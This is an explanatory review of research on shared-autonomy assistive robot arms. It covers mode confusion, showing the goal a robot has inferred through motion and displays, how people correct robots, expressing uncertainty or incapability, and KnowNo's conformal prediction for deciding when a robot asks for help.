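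To measure how much time switching takes, the researchers had six able-bodied people use a similar arm to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar. People spent an average of 17.4 percent of their time changing modes. They didn't get significantly faster at it, even after half an hour and an average of more than 100 switches. The 17.4 percent includes all the time the joystick was still before and after a switch, so some of it may be planning that people would have to do anyway.

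Herlant and colleagues then tested whether a robot could predict when people would switch modes. Fifteen people steered a simulated robot across a flat map, with one mode for horizontal movement and one for vertical. When the researchers added a delay to each switch, some people took a longer route to avoid switching. An algorithm calculated which mode offered the faster route to the goal from each point on the map, counting the time for key presses and switches. People were already in the faster mode between 73 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the map.

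In the final experiment, 13 able-bodied people used the same maps with a robot that switched modes for them. An "automatic" version switched when the robot entered a region where the other mode was faster, and the person could switch back. A "forced" version returned to the faster mode after every move. People preferred the robot's help to switching manually (p = 0.004), but it didn't make them significantly faster.

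The researchers hadn't told people which trials would include automatic switching, and many were visibly startled the first time it happened. All but two of them soon strongly preferred it. They liked the forced version about as much as the automatic one, probably because the robot usually chose the mode they wanted anyway. The robot knew the goal, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a switch based on a wrong guess.

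*LAMS* (2025), which uses a language model to switch modes, notes that the calculation by Herlant and colleagues becomes impractical for a real arm with many joints. It also describes a method by Gopinath and colleagues that switches to the mode where the person's next command will best distinguish between the possible goals. This makes the person's input more legible to the robot, but it depends on the robot recognizing intent well.

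Other designs need fewer switches because each mode can do more. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user point the gripper with a sweeping motion and then drive it in that direction. In a study with three tasks, this reduced mode switches by 33 percent and completion time by 31 percent. *In Time and Space* (2023) tested a system that suggests combinations of movements to the user, which also reduced switches, time and perceived workload. The user decides whether to accept a suggestion, so it is less likely to surprise them than an automatic switch.

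### The inferred goal as a hidden mode

In shared autonomy, the goal a robot has inferred works like a mode because it changes how the arm responds to the same joystick command. The same forward push makes the arm veer toward a cup if the robot has inferred that the person wants the cup, or toward a tissue if it has inferred the tissue. Usually no light or label shows the inferred goal, which can change whenever the person moves the joystick. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions can therefore easily be present.

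People are poor at reading this hidden mode from standard assistance. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 20 people steered a simulated robot toward one of two neighboring targets, and the program paused halfway. With standard assistance, they said in only 38 percent of trials that the robot had understood them. They identified the goal it had inferred in 54 percent, barely better than guessing. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with a fork and a spoon that lie close together.

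The following failure is hypothetical, calculated by applying the control-sharing rules from *Legible Shared Autonomy* to an invented table layout. That study didn't test what happens when a robot is confident and wrong. The hand starts 50 cm in front of a cup and a tissue, with the cup 5 cm left of center and the tissue 5 cm right of it. The person wants the tissue.

1. **The robot settles on the cup.** It gives the cup a probability of 0.8, perhaps because the person's first movement went slightly to the left.
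2. **The two directions agree.** The objects are only 11 degrees apart as seen from the start, so the arm moves roughly as the person expects. Each centimeter that the person steers toward the tissue is also 0.98 cm of progress toward the cup, so the robot learns almost nothing from it.
3. **The arm seems to resist.** If the robot's belief is still 0.8 halfway there, the person has 44 percent of the control and the robot has 56 percent. The arm moves about 13 degrees to the left of where the person is steering.
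4. **The person pushes harder.** If they keep steering straight toward the tissue, each centimeter favors the tissue by only 0.08 cm, which the robot can easily treat as noise. The robot's model of the person counts the effort of a push equally under every goal, so the effort itself is no sign that the guess is wrong.
5. **The person steers farther to the right.** To make the arm head for the tissue, they have to aim 40 degrees to the right, although the tissue is only 11 degrees to the right. If there is a plate 31 degrees to the right, this push fits the plate better than the tissue, and the robot may infer a new wrong goal.
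6. **The person lets go to see what is happening.** With no input, the robot takes full control and carries on toward whichever object it has inferred.

The last step is a typical mode error. Under direct control, letting go of the joystick stops the arm, but here it hands the task to the robot. Without the plate, the sideways push in step 5 would favor the tissue by about 0.25 cm per centimeter, three times as much as steering straight toward it, and the robot would probably correct itself. The failure is therefore more likely on a crowded table or when the person gives up early.

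### How assistance affects the sense of control

A robot's help can make people feel less in control even when the robot has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured people's sense of agency, the feeling that their actions bring about what happens. According to one prominent theory, people compare the result they expected with the result they see, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency.

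Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The joystick set the speed, and the arm's direction came from

output = α · robot's command + (1 − α) · user's command,

where α is the robot's share of control. The robot's command always pointed straight at the correct object. Each person tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing the value, then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

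People rated their control lower as the robot's share rose, and higher on trials where the hand took a longer path (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues see the link with path length as a possible trade-off between sense of agency and performance. But a larger robot share both shortens the path and lowers the ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control is inefficient in itself. In some trials with a lot of assistance, the path was close to the shortest possible and the ratings were still above neutral.

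Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate part of this feeling while it moves by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual direction. Ratings were lower when this angle was larger. In the tissue example, the angle is 13 degrees when the arm first seems to resist and 29 degrees when the person steers far to the right to compensate. A robot might treat a large, lasting angle as a sign that its guess is wrong.

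In another part of the study, people set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was close to 0.5 in about 54 percent of the 192 trials, but the dial also started there. In two thirds of the trials, people never changed the setting, perhaps because adjusting it while steering took too much attention.

Collier and colleagues recruited participants from the general population and warn that people with disabilities may experience control differently. They describe a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries either controlled a robotic arm manually or let it work autonomously. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In a feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people with mobility impairments also tended to prefer options that took more effort but gave them more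 control. Yet the JACO users gave up on meals because manual control was so laborious. People seem to want to decide what the arm does without having to manage every movement.

### What could prevent the confusion

A mode indicator is easy to add, and Kinova, which makes the JACO, was developing a screen to show the mode more clearly than the four lights do. But a person has to look away from the robot's hand to read an indicator, and Woods and Sarter's findings suggest that people often miss changes on a display. An indicator for the goal the robot has inferred has the same drawback, but the robot's motion can show that goal where the person is already looking.

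A sound or vibration could announce each change without requiring the person to look away. This might have prevented the initial surprise among Herlant and colleagues' participants. But if the robot rates two objects as about equally likely goals, its leading guess may change several times in a few seconds. It would be better to announce a new goal only once the robot rates it as clearly more likely. Woods and Sarter also warn that automation tends to demand the most work when people are already busiest, so frequent announcements could come at the worst time.

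The robot could also wait for the person to confirm the goal before it acts. Suppose confirming takes 2 seconds, about as long as many of the mode switches that Herlant and colleagues timed, and undoing a wrong grasp takes 15 seconds. Confirmation then saves time on average if the robot would otherwise be wrong more than about 13 percent of the time. It makes more sense before pouring a drink than before each small movement, especially for someone who finds pressing a button difficult. To decide when to ask, the robot also has to estimate its own uncertainty.

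Limiting how fast the robot takes over gives the person more time to object, but it can also hide the change. Participants in the study by Collier and colleagues usually noticed a difference of 0.2 in the robot's share of control between two trials, but not a difference of 0.1. A person might therefore not notice a gradual takeover until the robot has most of the control.

Limiting the robot's total share of control is safer. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the person's share can fall to 20 percent when the robot is confident and close to its goal. If the person then pulled straight back at full speed, the arm would still move forward at 60 percent of full speed until the robot changed its belief about the goal. If the person always kept at least half the control, the same pull would stop or reverse the arm. The arm should also stop when the person lets go, as it did in the study by Collier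 and colleagues, although someone who tires easily would then have to keep holding the joystick.

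## How can a robot show which goal it has inferred, and does this improve people's corrections?

A robot can show the goal it has inferred through its motion, a display or a signal the person feels. In experiments, people who could see the robot's guess steered less. There is much less evidence that they got better at correcting wrong guesses.

### From the robot's own goal to its belief

When a robot chooses its own goal, an observer has to work out what that goal is. In shared autonomy, the person chooses the goal and only needs to find out whether the robot has inferred it correctly. If so, they can let go of the joystick; otherwise, they need to correct the robot before its arm moves far in the wrong direction.

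The robot's belief about the person's goal can be strong or weak, and it changes as the person steers, so the robot can't plan one legible path in advance. The arm's motion also combines the robot's command with the person's. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, point out that to see the robot's contribution, people must either understand how it assists or mentally subtract their own commands.

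### Revealing a belief one movement at a time

The robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* chooses a new movement 30 times a second. It first updates its belief from the joystick, using a noisily rational model of the person:

P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β · (progress toward the goal − effort)).

Bayes' rule then gives the new belief. In the earlier example, a cup and a tissue are 50 cm in front of the hand, with the cup 5 cm to the left and the tissue 5 cm to the right. If β is 1 per centimeter, pushing 1 cm straight toward the tissue raises the odds that it is the goal by 2 percent, while pushing 1 cm directly to the right raises them by 22 percent.

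The robot then uses the same model to score the legibility of its own possible movements. This score is the log-probability of a movement under the inferred goal minus its log-probability under the strongest rival goal. The effort is the same under both goals, so it cancels. This leaves a constant plus β times the difference between the movement's progress toward the inferred goal and its progress toward the rival. The same difference in progress determines the probabilities in the legibility score, but here it covers only a single step, so it is quick to compute.

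Finally, the robot picks the movement with the highest value of

λ · legibility − distance left to the inferred goal.

The robot compares full-speed motions in directions within a cone around the straight line to the inferred goal. With λ = 0, it gives standard assistance. In the tissue example, if a centimeter counts equally in both terms and the cone is wide enough, the robot aims 11 degrees to the right of the tissue with λ = 1, 42 degrees with λ = 5, and 59 degrees with λ = 10. These angles depend on the units, so they don't describe the robots in the experiments.

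The arm blends this movement with the person's command. The person's share of control is

0.6 − 0.4 · confidence factor · nearness factor.

The confidence factor rises from 0 at a belief of 0.6 to 1 at certainty, and the nearness factor rises from 0 far from the goal to 1 close to it. In the simulated task described below, a robot that was certain of the goal from the start would leave the person about 46 percent of the control at first and 30 percent halfway to the nearer target.

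Under this rule, confidence affects only how far the arm departs from the person's command, not the direction the robot chooses. If the robot put the probability that the goal is the tissue at 0.55, it would aim just as clearly to the right as it would at 0.95, so it would need another signal, such as hesitation, to show its doubt. The robot also has the least authority far from the goal, even though early information is the most useful. The paper's justification is that telling the goals apart matters most near them.

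### What happened when people used it

In the simulation, the two targets were only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the start. At the halfway pause described earlier, the 20 participants identified the inferred goal in 54 percent of trials with standard assistance and said the robot had understood them in 38 percent. Both figures rose to 96 percent with λ = 5 and 99 percent with λ = 10. Participants also used the joystick significantly less with both legible settings.

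As legibility increased, ratings of intuitiveness on a ten-point scale rose from 3.9 to 6.7 and then to 8.4, but ratings of collaboration rose from 4.3 to 7.0 and then stayed there. Some people found the robot too assertive at the strongest setting (λ = 10) and preferred the milder one.

The 96 and 99 percent figures probably overstate how well people would notice a mistake. The study counts "yes, it understood me" as a sign that people perceived the robot's understanding, which makes sense only if the robot was usually right. If it was, someone who assumed that the robot agreed with them would have scored well by naming their own target. People didn't do this with standard assistance, so the motion clearly gave them some information, but confirming a correct guess is easier than recognizing a wrong one.

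Fifteen other people steered a real arm toward one of two small boxes, with λ set to 0 or 1. Legible motion reduced their average joystick input by 27 percent but lengthened the task by 12 percent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. If this input was averaged over time, as in the simulation, total input per reach fell by only about 18 percent, because each reach took longer. Intuitiveness rose from 5.1 to 8.3. The researchers didn't pause the real arm to ask about its goal, because stopping it could have been unsafe, so they tested only in simulation whether people knew what the robot had inferred.

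Neither experiment tested a robot that was confident about the wrong goal. The paper acknowledges this and warns that legible motion with high authority could make a wrong belief more noticeable and harder to ignore. The mistake could also take more effort to correct. With λ = 10, a robot that had wrongly inferred the cup would swing left, away from the tissue, and the person would have to undo that swing as well.

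### Showing the belief on a display

Augmented reality overlays images on a person's view of the scene, so a robot can mark its inferred goal without taking a longer path. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), 27 people wore a headset while steering a robot to grasp objects on a table. One group saw no marks, another saw a sphere around the robot's inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere plus images of the gripper along its planned path.

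Without marks, people gave no input for an average of 33 percent of each successful grasp. This rose to 39 percent with the sphere, not a significant increase (p = 0.69), and to 58 percent with the sphere and the path (p = 0.01). Ratings of predictability followed the same pattern. Brooks and Szafir conclude that people may need to know both the goal and the route before they hand over control. An arm sometimes has to move away from an object to get around a joint limit, which can look like a mistake even to someone who knows the goal.

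This seems to conflict with the results for legible motion, which reduced people's input without showing them a route. The layout of the objects may explain the difference. Brooks and Szafir spread four objects across the table, so the arm's ordinary motion probably revealed much of what the sphere showed. Each group also had only nine people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of showing the goal alone.

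A display can also show the goals the robot considers less likely, which a single movement can't. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) drew a path to every plausible goal and made each path brighter as the robot's belief in that goal grew. For times when the person was looking elsewhere, they also built a wristband that squeezed the wrist and vibrated to suggest a direction to push.

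The wristband prompts the person when uncertainty about the goal is about to affect how well the robot moves. For each possible goal, the robot calculates how much worse its planned movement is than the best one, then averages these losses, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is. Suppose it considers two shelves equally likely, one 40 cm above the other, and its hand is level with the midpoint between them. With steps of 5 cm, the squared-distance measure that Mullen and colleagues use makes the average loss about six times as large 10 cm from the shelves as it is a meter away. The robot can therefore keep moving and ask only when the paths to the shelves diverge. It then suggests the pair of directions, such as up or down, that it expects to reveal the most about the goal.

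Ten people used four kinds of feedback while also playing a game on a separate screen. Augmented reality alone didn't significantly reduce the time they spent steering compared with an ordinary screen display (p = 0.55). Combining it with the wristband reduced that time compared with all the alternatives (p < 0.01). People scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, presumably because they could stop watching the robot. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened the results for augmented reality. Legible motion needs no headset, but like augmented reality, it doesn't help someone who is looking away.

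### Making the person's next input more informative

A robot can also switch to the control mode in which the person's next command reveals the most about their goal. Gopinath and Argall called this inverse legibility in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, because it makes the person's actions legible to the robot. If a cup and a tissue are side by side and the joystick controls one direction at a time, a push forward fits both objects about equally. If the robot first switches to left-right mode, a single push can show which object the person wants.

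In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), eight people controlled a real robot arm with a joystick or with switches in a headrest. Participants could press a button to request the control mode in which their commands would reveal the most about their goal. The robot found this mode by simulating a push in each direction and calculating how far the probabilities of the goals would separate.

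The button significantly reduced the number of presses people needed with the headrest. With the joystick, the requests offset the mode switches they saved. Tasks took about as long with the feature as without it, and people completed 92.5 percent of trials with it and 97.9 percent without it. They often requested an informative mode and then left it without giving a command. Gopinath and Argall suspect that people didn't understand how their input would help the robot.

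Gopinath and colleagues later had the robot change its position as well as its mode. For each nearby position, it calculates how much information the next input would carry:

information = Σ b(g) · Σ P(input | g, position) · log [P(input | g, position) / P(input | position)],

where b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g. The outer sum covers the goals and the inner sum covers the possible inputs. Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If a person would push right with probability 0.9 whichever they wanted, the input carries no information. If they would push right for one goal and left for the other, each with probability 0.9, it carries 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

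In this system the person and the robot take turns, so people can see what the robot does by itself. When the robot is unsure of the goal, it moves to the nearby position that scores highest for informativeness, minus a penalty for distance from the likely goals. When it is confident, it moves toward the goal it has inferred. Nine people tested this with a simulated robot, which they controlled by sipping and puffing through a tube. They needed significantly fewer turns and mode switches and finished sooner than with a robot that always moved toward the most likely goal.

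Participants rated the new robot as faster at figuring out their goal, but the comparison robot as better at helping them move toward it. A move the robot makes to gather information about the goal can lead away from the direct route, so it may not look like help.

### How feedback changes what people do

People steer a robot differently once they can see what it has inferred, so the robot should interpret their input differently. Hoegerman and colleagues tested the effect on steering with 25 people online and 10 who steered a real arm. In half of the interactions, a screen showed the percentage probability that the robot assigned to each goal. People gave significantly less input when they could see these probabilities. The researchers also conclude that people intervened more when the robot was wrong, but their reported tests only establish the overall drop in input.

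In standard shared autonomy, as in the earlier example, the effort of a push tells the robot nothing about the goal. Hoegerman and colleagues changed this for robots that display their beliefs. In their model, the cost of a push is

change in distance to the goal + (displayed belief in that goal) · (size of the push).

A person who sees that the robot has already inferred their goal has little reason to push it. If they push anyway, the robot treats the push as evidence that it inferred the wrong goal.

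Suppose the robot displays a probability of 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the tissue, and the person pushes 1 cm straight toward the tissue from the starting position used earlier. With β = 1, the standard model raises the tissue's probability from 0.200 to 0.203, while the new model raises it to 0.32. The larger update addresses one cause of the mode confusion described earlier, in which a person pushed harder and the robot learned almost nothing.

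But the robot can't tell which goal is right from the effort alone. A push of the same size straight toward the cup would raise its belief in the tissue almost as much, to 0.31. Someone who keeps steering out of habit, or who hasn't looked at the screen, could therefore make the robot abandon a correct guess. If there are only two goals and they lie in nearly the same direction, repeated pushes straight toward the tissue bring the belief to only about 0.51. To raise it further, the person has to push sideways or get close enough for the directions to the two goals to differ.

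In a final study, 12 people did three kitchen tasks with no display, with a display and standard learning, or with a display and the new method. They gave the least input with the new method in all three tasks. The new method also gradually gives the robot more control while the person isn't pushing, so the reduction in input may not come entirely from the new model of the person.

Legible motion has the same problem. The robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* changes how people steer by revealing its belief, but it interprets their input as if that belief did not affect them.

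### How people correct a robot they supervise

Displays and legible motion can improve corrections only if they help people notice mistakes sooner or judge them more accurately. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested this with 60 people who supervised a robot arm as it placed colored shapes into matching holes. People could grab the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was about to fail. The arm was moving toward its own planned target, so the results apply only indirectly to shared autonomy.

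Each person watched 64 placements. The robot would have succeeded without help in either 25 or 75 percent of them, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. Ten people saw each of the six combinations. Half of the robot's planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong color, and the other half missed the holes. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that successful placements would earn them more money. In fact, its movements were fixed in advance, and everyone received the full payment.

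The table gives the results as the paper reports them. The last three rows combine all three kinds of motion.

| | Robot succeeding 25% of the time | Robot succeeding 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Time before first correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Time before first correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
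| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected placements | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot more, correct it later and miss more of its failures. To explain the reversal, they suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

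However, the figures in the table are inconsistent. The less competent robot was going to fail in 48 of its 64 placements. If people missed 11.3 percent of those failures, failures must make up at least 8.5 percent of the uncorrected placements, and more likely about a quarter. The paper reports 4.1 percent. If the labels of the two groups were swapped, the rates in the preceding two rows would imply about 4 and 9 percent, close to the reported 4.1 and 7.1. A swap would also reverse the findings about competence and make them match the predictions. The published averages can't show whether the labels were swapped, so the direction of the effect needs checking against the original data.

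The findings on legibility don't depend on those labels. Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting, and there was no evidence that it led them to correct sooner. With ten people per combination, the study could have missed a real benefit. The failures may also have been hard to reveal through motion. A robot about to miss the right hole by a few centimeters moves almost exactly like one about to hit it, so exaggerating the path can't help much.

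The researchers also compared the physical effort of each correction, measured from the torque on the arm over time, with how precisely it placed the shape. Corrections that took more effort tended to be slightly more precise. For the robot labeled less competent, this correlation was weaker with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). The analyses of timing and effort treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, so these results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

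Missed corrections matter most when a robot treats the lack of a correction as approval, because it then learns to repeat the failure. An unnecessary correction wastes effort but still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task. The researchers suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes so that people correct it less often when it is right. If the labels were swapped, people were already missing too many of the competent robot's failures, and following this advice would make them miss more.

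## How can a robot show that it is unsure or unable?

Legible motion shows a robot's best guess but not how sure it is, so a person may let it carry on when it needs help. The help it needs depends on the problem. If the robot doesn't know whether the person wants the bottle or the cup, the person can tell it which. If it knows they want the cup but isn't sure that the object in front of it is the cup, they can turn on a light or move whatever is blocking its camera. If it has found the cup but can't lift it, they have to pick up the cup themselves or give the robot another job.

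Many signals don't show whether a robot is unsure or unable. As *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* points out, a hesitating robot may be cautious, giving way, replanning or failing. A robot in shared autonomy can also signal doubt by leaving more control to the person, but this doesn't reveal the cause either.

### Hesitating over the same object

When two people reach for the same object at once, they often stop and start while they work out who will take it. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) recorded people making hesitant and ordinary reaching movements and had a robot arm reproduce them. In a survey of 86 people, viewers recognized hesitation in recordings of both the humans and the arm.

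In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) extracted the typical acceleration pattern of these hesitations and used it to design robot movements. People recognized the hesitation even while sharing a task with the robot, but it didn't significantly change the team's performance or people's opinion of the robot compared with the abrupt collision avoidance of industrial robots.

In later experiments, hesitation let the robot and the person negotiate through movement. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that generates hesitations in response to a conflict. A robot using this program did better than one that simply stopped. *Negotiating with robots* (Moon, 2017) reports that such exchanges can resolve conflicts faster and significantly improve the result of the task without making it less safe.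 These results may be better than the earlier ones because a robot that hesitates but may still go ahead gives the person something to respond to, but the experiments don't establish this, since they used different robots for comparison.

Moon also told Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, that people tended to yield to a very persistent robot. An assistive robot that never hesitated might therefore take an object even when the person needed it more.

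### Speed as a sign of confidence

A robot can also show doubt by moving more slowly or waiting longer before it acts. In *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, Hough and Schlangen (2017) tried this with a simple robot that understood spoken requests but couldn't speak. The robot updated its estimate of what the person wanted after every word.

In one of their examples, the person asks for the green object, but the speech recognizer mishears "green" as "grey" and the robot starts toward a blue one. The person corrects it, the robot changes direction, and the person confirms the new target with "right." A robot that moves slowly while its evidence is weak gives the person more time to correct it, which helps even if the person doesn't recognize the slowness as a sign of doubt.

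Hough and Schlangen compared two strategies by having people observe interactions with the robot. Observers could infer how well the robot had understood the request under both strategies. They could also reliably judge how unsure it was when it used the strategy that expressed more uncertainty.

*Investigating Fluidity for Human-Robot Interaction with Real-time, Real-world Grounding Strategies* (Hough and Schlangen, 2016) examined the trade-off between acting fluidly and first making sure of success. In simple situations, people thought the more fluid robot understood their speech better. A robot that keeps waiting for confirmation may therefore seem to understand less than it does.

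People can also attribute a robot's slow movement to something other than uncertainty, such as a full cup. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a robot's pauses and timing affected both how confident it seemed and what people assumed about the object it was handling.

### Doubt about what the robot perceives

Bector and colleagues developed a way for a robot arm without a face, voice or display to show that it is unsure of what it perceives. They describe its behavior with two measures from Laban's system for describing human movement, commitment and vigilance, each scored between −1 and 1. Commitment is high when the robot moves toward its task and negative when it withdraws. Vigilance is high when much of its motion goes into checking its surroundings.

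To turn these numbers into arm motion, they split the hand's velocity into a part along the line to the object and a part at right angles to it:

approach speed = speed · cos θ

change of viewing angle = speed · sin θ / distance,

where θ is the angle between the hand's motion and the line to the object. Suppose the hand is 50 cm from a cup and moves at 10 cm per second, 60 degrees off that line. It gets closer by 5 cm per second, which expresses commitment. Its view of the cup also turns by 0.17 radians, or about 10 degrees, per second, which expresses vigilance. A camera on the wrist stays pointed at the cup throughout.

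The arm has four basic movements: approach, retreat, pause and probe. In a probe, the hand circles the object at a constant distance. Bector and colleagues add a twitch, in which the joints move while the hand stays in place, so the arm seems to tilt its head or shiver.

They then define five states and animate the four that involve movement. Fifty-five people watched the animations and chose a label for each. The table gives the pure form of each state, although actual movements fall somewhere in between.

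| State | Commitment | Vigilance | Motion in the animation | Viewers who chose this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | −1 | Direct approach, one pause | 47 (85%) |
| Curiosity | 1 | 1 | Approach with 20-degree sideways shifts, two pauses | 29 (53%) |
| Hesitance | About 0 | About 0 | Slow approach, five pauses, three retreats of 5 cm | 34 (62%) |
| Fear | −1 | 1 | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat, shivering | 38 (69%) |
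| Inactivity | −1 | −1 | None | Not tested |

Thirteen viewers mistook curiosity for hesitance, and 14 mistook hesitance for fear. The first mistake could matter in practice, because a curious robot is already gathering the information it needs, while a hesitant one may be stuck. Viewers saw all four animations together and could match some labels by elimination, so they would probably do worse with a single robot in a kitchen.

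In a second test, people compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature. Almost everyone (54 to 1) thought five retreats looked more hesitant than one. But longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach made the robot look both more hesitant and more fearful, so these cues show the strength of the robot's doubt more clearly than whether it is hesitation or fear.

The states also mix doubt with inability. Bector and colleagues stress that a robot can be unsure about an object but still physically capable of the task. Yet they define fear as high uncertainty with no capacity to cope, so a viewer who correctly recognizes fear still doesn't know whether to improve the robot's view or take over. In their method, designers still set the pauses and retreats by hand instead of calculating them from the robot's actual uncertainty.

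When there is more than one object on the table, probing could also make the robot's motion less legible. If the robot moves its arm in a sideways arc to give its camera a better view of the cup, it may look as if it is starting to reach for the bottle.

### Showing why a task fails

If a robot grasps a cup that is too heavy to lift and then stops, the person may think it is waiting for permission or has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the robot continue with an "attempt," a motion that resembles the successful action as closely as the robot's limits allow. The hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, as if the arm were straining to lift it. If a shelf won't move, the hand stays against it while the elbow, shoulder and base move forward.

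Let d be the displacement the hand would have made if the task had succeeded, and m the displacement of another part of the robot, such as the elbow. The planner finds the motion that minimizes

−Σ |m| · |d| · (cos θ)ᵏ + w · roughness,

where θ is the angle between m and d, the sum covers the other body parts, and w sets the importance of smooth motion. The hand has to stay where it got stuck, and the arm must not hit anything.

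The exponent k determines how much direction matters. With k = 1, a 20 cm elbow movement that is 60 degrees off gets the same score as a 10 cm movement in the right direction. This setting produced an exaggerated lift in which the elbow twisted inward. With k = 3, the value used in the user studies, the misdirected movement would have to be 80 cm long to get that score. Kwon and colleagues also tried copying the joint angles of a successful action, but this moved the elbow down when the robot was supposed to be lifting.

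Two preliminary studies with 60 people each helped refine the motion. People found it clearest when the attempt was faster than the return to the starting position and when the robot repeated it three times.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the attempts, and half saw the robot repeatedly move back and try again. Of those who saw the attempts, 95 percent ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60 percent of the others. They also ranked the correct cause of failure higher, at an average of 1.98 out of five compared with 3.02. People who saw the attempts rated the robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it.

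People's recognition of the robot's goal improved most for pushing, where touching a shelf reveals little about it. With lifting, people could usually tell the goal as soon as the robot reached for the cup. People also can't tell from an attempt whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, but either way they know to take over.

The method works only when the robot knows where its hand should go but can't move it there. It can't show that a grasp has failed or that the robot can't see the cup. Planning takes about half a second when the base stays still and a few seconds when it moves, so a robot could produce an attempt soon after detecting a failure.

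### When a question is worth asking

A robot should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting the person. In decision theory, this gain is the expected loss if the robot acts now, minus the expected loss if it first hears the answer and then chooses the best action.

Suppose the robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the person wants the bottle and a 0.3 probability that they want the cup, and that fetching the wrong one wastes 15 seconds. If it fetches the bottle without asking, it wastes 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 seconds on average. A perfectly reliable answer would prevent that loss, so a question that takes the person 4 seconds is barely worth asking.

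If the robot mishears one answer in ten, it will still fetch the wrong object 10 percent of the time after asking, which loses 1.5 seconds on average. The gain from asking drops to 3 seconds, and the robot should act without asking. If it already gave the bottle a probability of 0.95, asking with the same error rate would gain nothing. Even after hearing "cup," the robot would give the bottle a probability of about 0.68 and still fetch it.

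Whether a robot should ask depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on how uncertain it is. If the person wants a soda and would be happy with either of two brands, a robot that is split 50–50 between them doesn't need to ask. If one of two pill bottles contains the wrong medicine, even a small chance of a mistake is reason to ask.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

This rule only works if the robot's probabilities are accurate, and language models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers instead of a single one, so that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

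Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then chooses among them as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability it gives each option is that option's score. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

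The threshold comes from 400 example scenes in which people have labeled the right option. For a failure rate of at most 15 percent, the basic method ranks the scores of the right options from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the threshold. If a new scene comes from the same source, its right option is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible places in this ranking, so its chance of reaching the threshold is at least 341/401, or 85 percent. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower, which keeps more options, so that the guarantee holds for 99 percent of the example sets they might have drawn.

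If the threshold is 0.2 and the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both scores exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.90, the robot puts it in without asking.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot must ask for help more often. In a test without a physical robot, a version of GPT-3.5 with a strong bias toward certain answer letters needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2, at the same rate of correct plans.

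For plans with several steps, KnowNo sets the threshold using the lowest score given to a correct action in each example sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. The table shows results from two tests with physical robots.

| | Sorting toy food, several steps | Kitchen tasks, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
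| Completed tasks without any help | 38% | 51% |
| How often KnowNo asked | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |

A simpler method added options in order of their scores until the total passed a threshold. To plan as well as KnowNo, it had to ask for help in 72 percent of the sorting steps and 81 percent of the kitchen tasks. KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92 percent of the sorting trials, which could tire someone who relies on the robot all day.

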